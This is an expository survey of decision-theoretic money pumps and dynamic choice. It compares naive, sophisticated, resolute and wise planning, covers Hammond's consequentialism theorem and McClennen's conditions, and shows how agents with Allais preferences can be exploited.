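That pump also shows that a plan must specify the route to an outcome as well as the outcome. Suppose the agent plans to reach B by accepting the first two offers and refusing the third. After the first trade, it could just as well refuse the second offer, accept it when it is repeated, and still get B. Rabinowicz concludes that the agent must judge the routes to an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Once it has adopted the plan, it must think it better to reach B by the planned route than by another.

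Resoluteness protects the agent only if A-minus fails the test in the second step, as Rabinowicz assumes. Schwartz's earlier rule permits A-minus, so a resolute agent using that rule might plan to pay and then do so.

### When no plan is worth adopting

The second step can also fail, because an agent with a vicious cycle of preferences has no outcome to plan for. Rabinowicz calls this a genuine quandary. McClennen rules out such cycles because he thinks a reasonable way of evaluating options must always leave the agent something acceptable to choose.

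The uncovered-choice rule meets that demand, since at least one outcome on any finite menu is uncovered. But this helps only an agent that accepts the rule. If a candidate finds each of three contracts unacceptable because another on the desk is better, the rule gives her no reason to change her mind.

Rabinowicz reports that Sobel saw a problem even with benign cycles. When an agent leans towards an option, it becomes more confident that it will choose that option. This can change what it expects from the alternatives, and one of them may then look better. If this happens with every option in turn, the agent never settles on a plan, even though several options looked acceptable when it started thinking.

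### Why the agent doesn't stray

Suppose the agent has a plan, such as the plan for B in the standard pump. When it holds B at node 3 and the exploiter offers A-minus, nothing outside the agent stops it from accepting.

In his book, McClennen explains that adopting a plan changes how the agent ranks its later options. Before the first trade, the agent thinks that only A-minus is acceptable in a choice between A-minus and B. After making two trades under the plan, it thinks that only B is acceptable, so at node 3 it no longer wants to accept the trade. In 1997 McClennen added two other possibilities: adopting a plan might make the agent unable to depart from it, or the agent might keep its old preferences but also prefer to be steadfast. He expected the right account to combine all three, but admitted that he hadn't worked it out. Gustafsson has since distinguished six versions of resoluteness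 and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

Rabinowicz argues that a resolute agent faces a new choice at each node, where it could leave the plan, and each time it decides to stay. He is answering the objection that an agent that can choose a plan and then follow it automatically has an extra option at the first node, so it is no longer in the same decision problem.

McClennen describes the plan as an arrangement that the agent's present and future selves can all accept, rather than an order from the earlier self. The distinction makes little difference to an agent with cyclic preferences, whose preferences are the same at every node, but it matters to the woman who fears brainwashing. If today's self decides alone, she buys both of today's bets and refuses to sell the second one back tomorrow, which saves her from a certain loss. But if the scepticism sets in, tomorrow's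 self will think the second bet was a bad buy. Rabinowicz suggests that McClennen might prefer a compromise in which she takes only the first bet, the one deal that both selves like.

### What foresight costs

McClennen's main argument for resoluteness is the pragmatic one that resolute agents do better by their own standards. In *Connections* (1990), a chapter of his book, he calls resoluteness a "pragmatically defensible" solution for agents whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.

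*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to stream one episode of a TV show during a coffee break but, after watching it, would rather watch another. They seem to do better by their own standards if they just stop, without spending resources to force themselves to. A sophisticated viewer who can't count on stopping has to spend those resources or skip the first episode.

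A decision tree in Verbeek (2007), *Justifying Rational Choice*, shows the same thing with three outcomes. At the first node, the agent can take B or go on to a choice between A and C. Given all three at once, it would choose A. It prefers B to C, but when only A and C are left, it prefers C to A.

- An agent that sets out for A without checking whether it will follow through ends up with C. Verbeek calls this agent myopic, though in Gustafsson's terms it is naive.
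- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take C, so it takes B at the first node.
- A resolute agent goes on and takes A.

The resolute agent gets A, the outcome that all of them would have picked from the full menu. But Verbeek finds it unclear in what sense the resolute agent has done better, because nothing so far shows that A is the best outcome. An agent with the same cyclic preferences as the candidate in the dean's office could make the same choices, and no outcome is best for such an agent.

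Verbeek also discusses a more general objection from the philosopher David Velleman. Choosing a decision procedure for its results is itself a decision. If the procedure being tested also governs that decision, the argument for it is circular. Verbeek thinks this objection will persuade only people who already regard the choice of a procedure as a question of truth. A thoroughgoing pragmatist will reply that only success matters. Verbeek himself thinks success counts for something in judging a procedure, but is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the procedure is rational.

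### The Upfront pump, plan by plan

Verbeek's tree is the Upfront pump without its first offer, the chance to pay for A. In the Upfront pump, the sophisticated agent accepts that offer, and once it has paid, it can no longer trade A away. In effect, it pays the exploiter to protect A from its own later choices. This is Strotz's precommitment, except that here the only threat comes from preferences the agent already has. A resolute agent can get the same protection without paying, by keeping to its plan.

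An agent that keeps to its plan still has to make one choice against its preferences. For each node, the table compares the outcome of the plan with the outcome the agent would get by making the other choice and following its preferences from then on.

| Plan | Node 1 (offer: A-minus) | Node 2 (offer: B) | Node 3 (offer: C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| for A | refuses: A over A-minus | refuses: A over B | refuses, though it prefers C to A |
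| for C | refuses: C over A-minus | refuses, though it prefers B to C | accepts: C over A |
| for B | refuses, though it prefers A-minus to B | accepts: B over C | – |
| for A-minus | accepts: A-minus over B | – | – |

The exploiter arranges the offers so that the agent prefers each one to what comes next. Every plan except the plan to pay therefore requires the agent to turn down an offer it prefers to the outcome it is aiming for.

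The plans differ in when the agent faces the hard choice. Under the plan for B, the agent faces it first and would then take B even without a plan. Under the plan for A, the hard choice comes last, when the agent has to refuse an offer it wants after refusing two it doesn't.

The plans for A, B and C also differ in how well they support McClennen's argument. An agent that plans for A ends up with the same contract as the sophisticated agent and more money. Verbeek's objection has no force here, because A is better than A-minus even if no outcome is best overall. An agent that plans for C also does better, since it prefers C to A-minus. But an agent that plans for B ends up with an outcome it likes less than A-minus, which the sophisticated agent gets. To say that it still does better, McClennen would have to hold that what is choiceworthy from the full menu matters more than what the agent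 prefers in a pair. Ahmed and Gustafsson disagree about whether it does. A resolute agent can avoid this dispute by planning for A.

### Three pumps and four policies

The next table shows where each policy leads in each pump, for an agent that uses the uncovered-choice rule whenever it considers more than two outcomes.

| Pump | Myopic | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A-minus | A, C or A-minus | C | A, B or C, as planned |
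| Repeated-offer | A-minus | B, C or A-minus | A-minus | A, B or C, as planned |
| Upfront | C | B or C | A-minus | A, B or C, as planned |

The Upfront pump catches the sophisticated agent but not the myopic one. The myopic agent refuses A-minus and then B, because it prefers the A it holds to either. It then accepts C, which it prefers to A, and never pays. Judging each offer only against what it holds protects the myopic agent, because it recognizes that taking the first offer would just be giving money away. The sophisticated agent accepts that offer only because of what it expects to do later.

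The naive agent is safe from the Upfront pump too. Whether it aims for A, B or C, it first refuses A-minus, and the exploiter never offers A-minus again. In the repeated-offer pump it may or may not pay, but it can't keep A, because it accepts whatever is offered at the last stage.

The myopic agent avoids one of the three pumps but pays in the other two, so that is not a reason to choose myopically. An exploiter who knows how a myopic or sophisticated agent chooses can pick a pump that works on that agent. Resolute agents avoid all three, whichever choiceworthy outcome they plan for.

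### Planning only what one will do

Rabinowicz points out that people vary in the self-control needed to keep to a plan, that this self-control tends to be weaker over longer periods, and that training can improve it. He therefore proposes a compromise between sophistication and resoluteness, which he calls wise choice. The agent considers only the plans it expects it would carry out if it adopted them. It picks a choiceworthy outcome of those plans and adopts a plan that leads to it.

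Like a sophisticated agent, a wise chooser predicts its own behaviour. But it makes a separate prediction for each plan, because adopting a plan may affect what it does later. It doesn't have to expect its later choices to be rational, as long as it takes them into account. An agent with no power to keep to a plan may choose as a sophisticated agent would, while a fully resolute one can consider every plan in the tree.

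The cases in between are less predictable, as the Upfront pump shows. Suppose the agent knows at which later nodes it could stick to a plan against its preferences.

| Where it can hold firm | Outcomes of the plans it would carry out | Choiceworthy outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | A-minus, B | A-minus |
| node 2 only | A-minus, B, C | A-minus, B, C |
| node 3 only | A, A-minus, B | A |
| both nodes | A, A-minus, B, C | A, B, C |

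An agent that can hold firm only at node 2 may still pay, because it can add C to its menu but not A, and without A nothing covers A-minus. An agent that can hold firm only at node 3 is certain to keep A. It can trust itself to refuse C at the end, so A is available, and A beats both of the other outcomes it could plan for. For this agent, holding firm at node 2 as well would only bring back a choice among three outcomes.

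### Computing a resolute plan

A resolute agent has to compare whole plans, and there may be a great many. Suppose chance takes the agent to one of twenty nodes, each with two options. Backward induction needs one comparison at each node, or twenty in all. But a plan includes a choice at every node, so there are 2²⁰ plans, just over a million. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (1998) looked for a way to find resolute choices without comparing every plan.

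Backward induction is a form of dynamic programming, which builds the best solution to a problem out of the best solutions to its parts. This works only if the best choice in one part of the tree doesn't depend on the other parts, but for a resolute agent it can depend on them. Jaffray's example is an agent that dislikes bets with unknown odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will toss a coin and draw one ball. The agent has two options, shown here with small illustrative sums.

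- It can take a ticket that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- It can wait for the coin toss and then bet on the ball. After heads, it can have $100 if the ball is red, or $2 for certain plus $100 if the ball is black. After tails, it has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

Once the coin has landed, a bet on black or yellow has unknown odds, while a bet on red has a one-in-three chance. If the agent dislikes unknown odds enough, it will bet on red even though betting on black or yellow pays an extra $2. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it compares the ticket with a bet on red. The ticket also has a one-in-three chance of winning the $100, because the coin is equally likely to pick out black or yellow, and it pays $1 more than the bet on red, so the agent takes it. But waiting,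 then betting on black after heads and on yellow after tails, would have won the $100 in exactly the same cases and paid $2 instead of $1. The sophisticated agent has therefore given up a dollar for certain.

A resolute agent would wait and follow the better plan. That plan requires betting on black after heads, which the agent can't work out by looking at that node alone. Jaffray shows why by making the ticket worthless and changing the bets available after tails to red or black, but not yellow. The coin then no longer evens out the unknown odds, and the best plan is likely to be red both times. The options after heads are the same as before, but the right bet has changed from black to red because of a branch that the agent can no longer reach.

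Jaffray's solution treats the agent at successive nodes as a team of cooperating selves. Each self has its own preferences about what still lies ahead, and only about that, but they share the goal of avoiding a dominated plan. A plan is dominated if some other plan never does worse and sometimes does better.

In the weakest form of cooperation, which Jaffray calls justifiable choice, each self promises only to avoid moves found solely in dominated plans. Deleting those moves leaves a smaller tree, on which backward induction works normally. This prevents money pumps because an agent that refuses to pay has the same opportunities and keeps the fee. For example, if A-minus counts as dominated by A, deleting the moves that lead only to A-minus and then reasoning backward gives A in the standard pump and B in the other two. However, the selves may choose moves from different undominated plans,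 and Jaffray constructs a case in which the resulting combination is dominated.

A stronger form of cooperation avoids this problem.

1. Assign several different sets of probabilities to the chance events. For each set, use dynamic programming to find the plan with the highest expected gain. If every probability is above zero, no other plan dominates the one found.
2. Keep only the moves that appear in these plans, which leaves a much smaller tree.
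3. Work backward through that tree. At each node, the self there chooses by its own preferences, but only among continuations that belong as a whole to one of the plans found in the first step.

Dynamic programming is valid in the first step because expected gains can be calculated branch by branch. The agent uses its real preferences only in the third step, when few plans are left to compare. The chosen plan is always undominated, but it may not be the one the agent would have liked best from the full list.

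Jaffray doubts that the selves would accept unlimited sacrifices for the sake of the team. In the last version of the procedure, a self rejects any continuation that is more than a fixed amount worse than the best one it could secure. The procedure then fails if every plan on the list is unacceptable to at least one self.

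## What did Hammond prove, and which of his conditions does each policy give up?

Jaffray's resolute agent can't decide how to bet after heads without considering what it would have done after tails. The economist Peter Hammond assumed instead that a choice depends only on what still lies ahead. In 1988 he showed that an agent that meets this condition and two others can't have cyclic preferences and must obey independence. Independence is the axiom that a preference between two prospects is unchanged when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. His proof doesn't rely on anyone exploiting the agent or losing money.

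Hammond had looked for such an argument because money pumps didn't satisfy him. In *Rationality in Economics*, he objects that an agent may become less willing to pay for each swap as its money runs down. He adds that a pump involves only choices between pairs, and gives no reason why a choice from a larger menu should follow those pairwise preferences. In *Peter J. Hammond*, an interview by Mongin (2021), he recalls that he thought of a better argument in Australia in 1974 or 1975, and that in 1980 he saw how to extend it to chance events.

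### The three conditions

Hammond's theorem starts with assumptions about behaviour and derives preferences from them. A rule of behaviour marks one or more moves as acceptable at each choice node of a tree. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) writes β(*T*, *n*) for the acceptable moves at node *n* of tree *T*, and *T*(*m*) for the part of the tree that starts at node *m*. *F*(*T*) is the starting menu, and Φ(*T*) is the set of outcomes that acceptable moves can lead to.

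Working backward through the tree gives both sets. At a choice node, *F* contains every prospect reachable along any branch, while Φ contains only those that the acceptable branches lead to. At a chance node, each set contains every mixture made by taking one prospect from each branch and weighting it by that branch's probability.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule covers every finite tree, and always accepts at least one move | β(*T*, *n*) is non-empty for every choice node *n* of every finite *T* |
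| Consistency in subtrees | Cutting off the earlier part of a tree changes nothing about what is acceptable in the rest | β(*T*(*m*), *n*) = β(*T*, *n*) |
| Consequentialism | Two trees with the same starting menu lead to the same outcomes, whatever their shape | if *F*(*T*) = *F*(*T*′), then Φ(*T*) = Φ(*T*′) |

The three conditions hold if and only if the agent always ends up with the best available prospect according to some ordering that satisfies independence. The ordering must be complete, so that it compares any two prospects, and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Any ordering that meets these requirements will do, though Hammond grants that some would be clearly irrational to follow.

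### Why a cycle can't survive

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and from any two accepts only the one it prefers. When all three are available, it must accept at least one, say A.

In the next tree, the agent can take B immediately or go on to a second node and choose between A and C. The menu hasn't changed, so by consequentialism A must still be a possible result. The agent can get A only by going on and then choosing it over C. But by consistency in subtrees, it chooses at the second node as it would if that node were the whole problem, and from A and C alone it accepts only C. So A can't have been acceptable from the full menu.

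A similar tree disposes of each of the other two outcomes.

| Suppose the agent accepts this from all three | Tree with the same menu | What it takes at the second node |
|---|---|---|
| A | take B, or go on to A or C | C |
| B | take C, or go on to A or B | A |
| C | take A, or go on to B or C | B |

The agent can't accept anything from the full menu, which contradicts the requirement that it always accept something. Calling the cycle benign doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the proof starts from the assumption that something on the full menu is acceptable.

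The same kind of tree yields the whole ordering. Here, x is at least as good as y if the agent accepts x when offered only x and y. This relation is complete because the agent must accept at least one option from every pair. The rest of the proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose the agent accepts x from some menu that also contains y. Build a tree in which it can take any of the other outcomes immediately, or go on to choose between x and y. The menu is the same, so x must be a possible result, and the agent must therefore accept x at the second node. So x is at least as good as y.
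2. Suppose that y is also at least as good as x. Then the agent accepts y at that second node too, and it has already accepted the move that leads there. So y is a possible result of the tree, and the agent must accept y from the original menu as well.
3. Now let x be at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, and offer all three. If the agent accepts z, step 2 makes y acceptable, and if it accepts y, step 2 makes x acceptable. So it accepts x in every case, and by step 1, x is at least as good as z.

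Completeness matters more here than its brief proof suggests. Hammond gives the example of a two-person group that ranks one option above another only if both members do. Both prefer a to c and b to d, but they disagree about every other pair. Given all four options, the group should choose a or b. But suppose it must first choose between two branches, one leading to a or d and the other to b or c. On the first branch b is no longer available, and b was the only reason to reject d, so the group may end up with d. The naive agent went wrong in the same way in the standard pump, where it lost its reason to reject A-minus once A was no longer available.

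### A tree that opens with chance

Now suppose a candidate prefers contract A to contract B, and a chance event comes first. With probability *p* she gets to choose between A and B. Otherwise she gets C. She can therefore have either a *p* chance of A or a *p* chance of B, with C otherwise in both cases.

1. If chance brings her to the choice, consistency in subtrees means that she chooses as she would if someone had simply offered her A or B. She takes A, so her behaviour in this tree leads only to the prospect containing A.
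2. Suppose that someone instead offers her the two prospects as lottery tickets, and she has to pick one before the draw. This tree has a different shape but the same menu. By consequentialism, she must pick the ticket with A.
3. If she had accepted either A or B at the later node, the same reasoning would have made both tickets acceptable.

Writing R for "is at least as good as", this gives

*p*A + (1 − *p*)C R *p*B + (1 − *p*)C if and only if A R B.

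The argument holds for any probability above zero, and A, B and C can themselves be lotteries, so the result is the independence axiom. Many people violate it, most famously in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

The probability has to be above zero because otherwise the theorem would require indifference between any two prospects. At *p* = 0 both tickets are C, so the candidate must be indifferent between them and therefore, by the formula, between A and B, whatever A and B are. Hammond avoids this by removing branches that have no chance of occurring. That is harmless for a single agent, but players in a game need to consider what would follow a move that no one should make. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond therefore gives such moves infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than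 any positive real number.

Independence and an ordering do not imply expected utility maximization. An agent can satisfy both while caring first about its chance of the best outcome and using its chance of the second-best only to break ties. It would give up a certainty of the second-best outcome for a gamble that yields the best with a one-in-a-billion chance and the worst otherwise. Hammond excludes such agents with a continuity condition. If a move stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach a limit, it must also be acceptable at the limit. An agent that meets this condition as well behaves as if it gave each outcome *y* a number *v*(*y*) and maximized the sum of *p*(*y*)*v*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability of *y*.

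Unknown odds require still more assumptions. Hammond describes an agent facing two states of the world. Relative to a neutral prize, the agent values a good prize at 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and a bad prize at −1 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. Given a choice of state, it would place either prize in state 1, as if that state were more likely when the prize is good and less likely when the prize is bad. This agent satisfies the three conditions, yet its choices don't reveal a view about which state is more probable.

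### Other things called consequentialism

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the doctrine that the value of an act's consequences determines whether the act is right. Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the word in 1958 for a view she was attacking. Hammond's condition doesn't specify which consequences are good, so both selfish and generous people can satisfy it. His 1992 paper connects the two ideas by building a form of utilitarianism on the theorem, but this requires extra ethical assumptions.

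Many economists use "consequentialist" in a narrower sense, for an agent whose current choices don't depend on outcomes it can no longer reach. Mark Machina, who defends preferences that violate independence, uses the word this way and rejects consequentialism in this sense. In Hammond's scheme, that amounts to rejecting consistency in subtrees.

The difference matters for Hammond's potential addict, who would choose to take the drug for a while and then stop if a single choice could guarantee that outcome. In the actual tree, the naive addict starts and doesn't stop, while the sophisticated addict never takes the drug. Both ignore history, so they are consequentialists in the narrower sense, but they violate Hammond's condition because the shape of the tree changes what they end up with.

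### The 2022 version

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates the theorem in terms of regret. Hammond uses "regret" to mean a mistake the agent could have foreseen, rather than bad luck or a feeling of disappointment. In his example, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41. The difference seems trivial until he realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

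Hammond now starts from preferences between pairs of outcomes, which determine which of the two, if either, would be regrettable. The preferences are "prerational" if outcomes on larger menus can also be marked as regrettable, never the whole menu, so that some rule of behaviour avoids regrettable outcomes in every finite tree. At every node, the rule must lead to all the unmarked outcomes and no others. Such a rule has to exist, but the agent doesn't have to follow it.

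Preferences pass this test if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle. The sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence for events with unknown odds. If two bets pay the same unless it rains, the choice between them should depend only on what they pay if it rains. Cyclic preferences therefore fail the test, as does the dislike of unknown odds in Jaffray's example.

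The new version is also more explicit about plans. The agent may make a fresh plan at every node, and it always makes the first move of its latest plan, so its behaviour is consistent in subtrees by definition. Hammond says that its successive plans will typically disagree, but calls this "really irrelevant". He is partly thinking of trees that grow unforeseen branches, where sticking to the original plan could itself be a mistake. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2025) covers trees of this kind.

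### McClennen's four conditions

Hammond's consequentialism holds that an agent should judge a plan by the prospect it leads to, and that choosing step by step should lead to the same result as choosing a plan all at once. McClennen uses four conditions to separate these ideas in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a book chapter comparing Hammond's approach with his own.

- Simple reduction: if the agent settles on a whole plan in a single choice, it accepts a plan if and only if it would accept that plan's prospect from the menu of all the prospects on offer.
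- Agreement: the plans that the agent accepts when it will move through the tree step by step are the ones it would accept in a single choice at the start. McClennen's abbreviation for this is NEC, for the coincidence of normal form (one choice of plan) and extensive form (the tree).
- Dynamic consistency: on reaching a node, the agent still chooses what its plan prescribed there.
- Separability: the agent chooses at a node as it would if the tree began there.

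McClennen reads Hammond as committed to simple reduction and agreement. McClennen's separability is in effect Hammond's consistency in subtrees. Hammond usually calls this "dynamic consistency", but McClennen uses that term for a different condition, which compares what the agent does with what it planned. Hammond's condition doesn't mention plans, and he points out that even the naive addict satisfies it.

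Each of the four conditions supplies one step of the argument against cycles. Suppose the cyclic agent accepts A from the full menu. Simple reduction implies that it accepts the plan for A in a single choice. Agreement implies that it also accepts that plan in the two-stage tree, where it can take B or go on to choose between A and C. Dynamic consistency requires it to still choose A at the second node. But separability requires it to choose there as if only A and C had ever been on offer, so it takes C. An agent that keeps its cyclic preferences must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. Verbeek used the same tree to compare policies, and it shows which condition each one gives up.

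| Policy | Its plan at the first node | Where it ends up | McClennen's condition it drops | Hammond's condition it drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | go on and take A | C | dynamic consistency | consequentialism |
| Sophisticated | take B | B | agreement | consequentialism |
| Resolute | go on and take A | A | separability | consistency in subtrees |

The naive agent makes the plan it would have made in a single choice, and then departs from it. The sophisticated agent carries out its plan, but in a single choice it would have chosen A. The resolute agent gets A in both the single choice and the sequence, because it follows its plan at the second node.

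The myopic agent belongs in the same category as the naive one, although it makes no plan to depart from. In the standard pump, it ends up with A-minus, which it would have rejected from the starting menu.

None of the three policies in the table gives up simple reduction. An agent whose ordering satisfies independence need not give up any of the conditions, because all three policies lead it to an outcome that is best by that ordering. Hammond had already found something similar for agents whose tastes change. He showed in 1976 that, under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choice are coherent only when they coincide, according to the summary in *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, a University of Warwick list of his papers.

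### What the theorem takes for granted

In *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, Levi (2012) quotes the opening of Hammond's 1988 paper, where Hammond calls it "an almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts are valued by their consequences. A resolute agent accepts this hypothesis, since it adopts the plan for A because of its consequences. But Hammond's theorem also assumes that the shape of the tree is irrelevant, which a sophisticated agent denies, and that earlier plans are irrelevant, which a resolute agent denies.

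The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion as an argument against a resolute agent. Because the domain is unrestricted, every subtree also counts as a separate tree. The description of a tree lists only choices, chances and consequences, so it cannot include a plan that the agent has already adopted. Consistency in subtrees then requires the agent to treat a choice between A and C, reached while following a plan to get A, in the same way as a choice between A and C with no earlier plan. McClennen's proposal is that these are different situations.

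Hammond finds the condition almost tautological because an agent at a node faces only the remaining subtree, and an earlier recommendation has no force if the agent would now do something else. One could even define behaviour at a node as behaviour in the subtree, which would make the condition hold automatically. But that definition wouldn't settle whether an earlier plan should affect the choice, because it would only prevent the theory from representing such an effect.

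His better reply is that if resolutions matter, they belong among the consequences. "C, after breaking a plan for A" is then a different outcome from plain C, and a resolute agent that avoids it violates nothing. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, shows that consequences can be stretched to include even events that never happen. In his example, you are leaving a room after an argument with your friend Barbara, and whether you slam the door depends on whether you think she would have shouted had you stayed. You are a consequentialist only if consequences include what Barbara would have done as well as what actually happens.

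This reply weakens the theorem, because the more detail the consequences include, the fewer decision trees share a menu and the less the theorem rules out. Hammond admits that consequentialism can become a tautology in this way, and says he would rather argue about what belongs among the consequences. Gustafsson made a similar complaint about agents that escape a pump by relabelling their outcomes.

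The domain is also a problem. The proofs depend on being able to attach any outcome to any branch, so they may require a tree that offers "C, after breaking a plan for A" to someone who never had a plan. Hammond wants his theory to cover every logically possible tree, even entirely hypothetical ones, but this one looks contradictory. Excluding such trees would be reasonable, but it might remove one that the proofs need. Broome's traveller raises the same difficulty, because he could never be offered one of the choices in his cycle.

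In the interview with Mongin, Hammond worries that if Machina and McClennen treat a subtree differently from a fresh tree when chance is involved, they should also do so when there is no chance, and then his own argument for having an ordering fails. He suspects that this won't trouble either of them, since both are happy to assume an ordering. That seems wrong about McClennen, at least. The abstract of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* presents both ordering and independence as principles that follow from plausible conditions and lose their usual support once those conditions are weakened.

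Hammond's other worry is harder to dismiss. If past resolutions count, an agent facing any tree has to ask what came before it. The group of two, for example, has to remember that b was once available in order to reject d. But there may have been an even earlier option, better than a for both members, which they passed up on the understanding that they would end up with b. No tree would then be certain to contain everything relevant to a choice. A defender of resolute choice can answer that the agent needs to know only which plan it adopted, but the plan is then still part of the problem, and Hammond's trees don't include it.

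Hammond writes in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality", the view that agents should maximize expected utility using their own probabilities. He presents them as a challenge to critics to explain how to decide in trees, instead of discussing only one-off choices. McClennen's resolute choice and Jaffray's team of cooperating selves are two such explanations.

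## Can an agent without cyclic preferences be pumped?

An agent that ranks every prospect from best to worst, without cycles, can still pay for something it could have kept for free if it violates independence, the axiom that Hammond derived from his three conditions. As with cyclic preferences, a scheme that works against an agent who chooses in one way may fail against an agent who chooses in another.

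### The Allais preferences

Suppose someone prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, because the odds are almost the same and the first prize is five times as big. But they also prefer $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing.

These two preferences don't form a cycle, but no expected utility maximizer could have both. Let u(x) be the value of winning x, with u($0) = 0. The first preference requires 0.10 × u($5M) > 0.11 × u($1M). The second requires u($1M) > 10/11 × u($5M), and multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives 0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M), which contradicts the first. The preferences also violate independence, because the tickets in the first pair are the options in the second pair, each mixed with an 89% chance of nothing.

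Maurice Allais's original example used the same two tickets for one choice, but its other choice was slightly different. It was between a sure $1 million and a ticket with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Lotito reports that most people choose the sure million from that pair and the 10% ticket from the other. Bradley and Stefánsson give two possible reasons in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. People may want to avoid the regret of ending up with nothing when they could have had a million, or they may care more about eliminating a risk than about reducing it by the same amount.

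The statistician Howard Raiffa turned the problem into a sequence in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one. If it is orange, the agent gets nothing. If it is white, the agent chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million ("the gamble").

Before the draw, planning to take the million gives the agent an 11% chance of $1 million. Planning to gamble gives it a 10% chance of $5 million, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. The agent therefore prefers the plan to gamble. But after drawing a white ball, it would rather have the sure million, and it can foresee this change before it draws.

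Raiffa asked whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether a choice made at 8:55, before a draw at 9:00, should differ from one made at 9:05. The natural answer to both questions is no, which rules out Allais's choices. Preferring the gamble to the sure million wouldn't prevent a change of plan either. If an orange ball paid $1 million instead of nothing, an agent with Allais's original preferences would plan to take the million after a white ball, and would then want to switch to the gamble.

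### Paying to swap, then paying to swap back

In the first scheme, the agent starts with the 11% ticket, which pays $1 million if the ball is white. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to swap it for the 10% ticket at a fee of, say, $100. If the agent accepts and then draws a white ball, the exploiter offers to replace the 10% ticket with a sure $1 million for another $100.

The myopic agent accepts both offers because it likes each trade when the exploiter makes the offer. The naive agent plans to buy the 10% ticket and keep it, but after drawing a white ball it prefers the million and pays to swap back. Both agents lose money whichever ball they draw.

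| Ball | If the agent had kept its first ticket | After the trades |
|---|---|---|
| orange | nothing | a loss of $100 |
| white | $1 million | $1 million less $200 |

The sophisticated agent predicts that if it bought the 10% ticket, it would swap back and end up with its original ticket, having paid the fees, so it refuses the first offer. The resolute agent accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It has spent $100, but on a ticket that it preferred and couldn't have had for free.

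This scheme therefore has the same weakness as the standard pump. A defender of the Allais preferences can blame the loss on the agent's failure to look ahead.

### Paying to remove a choice

The second scheme works on an agent that looks ahead. This time the agent starts with the 10% ticket. It knows that if it draws a white ball, the exploiter will offer to swap its gamble for the sure million at no charge. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to cancel that later offer for $100, which locks in the 10% ticket.

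1. The sophisticated agent predicts that after a white ball it would take the million.
2. So if it refuses to pay now, it will in effect have an 11% chance of $1 million.
3. It prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, even with $100 taken off.
4. It pays.

The agent could have had the same ticket for free by refusing to pay and then refusing the million. The exploiter can charge almost as much as the agent would pay to have the 10% ticket rather than the 11% one. That could be a large sum, since the 10% ticket pays $500,000 on average and the 11% ticket pays $110,000.

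| Policy | Swap and swap back | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | pays twice if the ball is white, once if not | refuses to pay, then takes the million if the ball is white |
| Naive | pays twice if the ball is white, once if not | refuses to pay, then takes the million if the ball is white |
| Sophisticated | keeps the 11% ticket | pays to keep the 10% ticket |
| Resolute | buys the 10% ticket and keeps it | keeps the 10% ticket for free |

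The myopic and naive agents avoid the lock-in fee, but they end up with the 11% chance of $1 million, which they liked less at the start. The resolute agent escapes both schemes.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, distinguishes two kinds of precommitment. An agent may use outside help to carry out the best plan it could otherwise have expected to follow, or to carry out the plan it prefers. She classes the second kind with resolute choice. A sophisticated agent that pays the lock-in fee is buying this second kind of help, so it gets the same outcome as the resolute agent, minus the fee. She also notes that such help, strictly speaking, changes the decision tree by adding an option, which in this case the exploiter adds in order to sell it.

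Paying ends the series, so the proof by contradiction from the Upfront pump works here too, and Binmore's worry about backward induction doesn't arise.

Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that Allais preferences are irrational because they violate a limited form of independence. But he concedes that defending the versions of independence strong enough to support expected utility theory requires notably stronger assumptions, so the case against Allais preferences is firmer than the case for the whole axiom.

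### Risks already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) denies that the agent must change its mind after a white ball. On his view, the 89% risk of getting nothing has passed by then but may still affect what the agent should choose. Lotito quotes Machina's distinction between risk that is gone because the agent has "consumed" or "borne" it and risk that is gone because it is irrelevant.

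Machina's agent includes past risk when it compares its options. After a white ball, it still compares a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million, as it did before the draw, so it still prefers the gamble. It therefore refuses to swap back in the first scheme and refuses to pay in the second.

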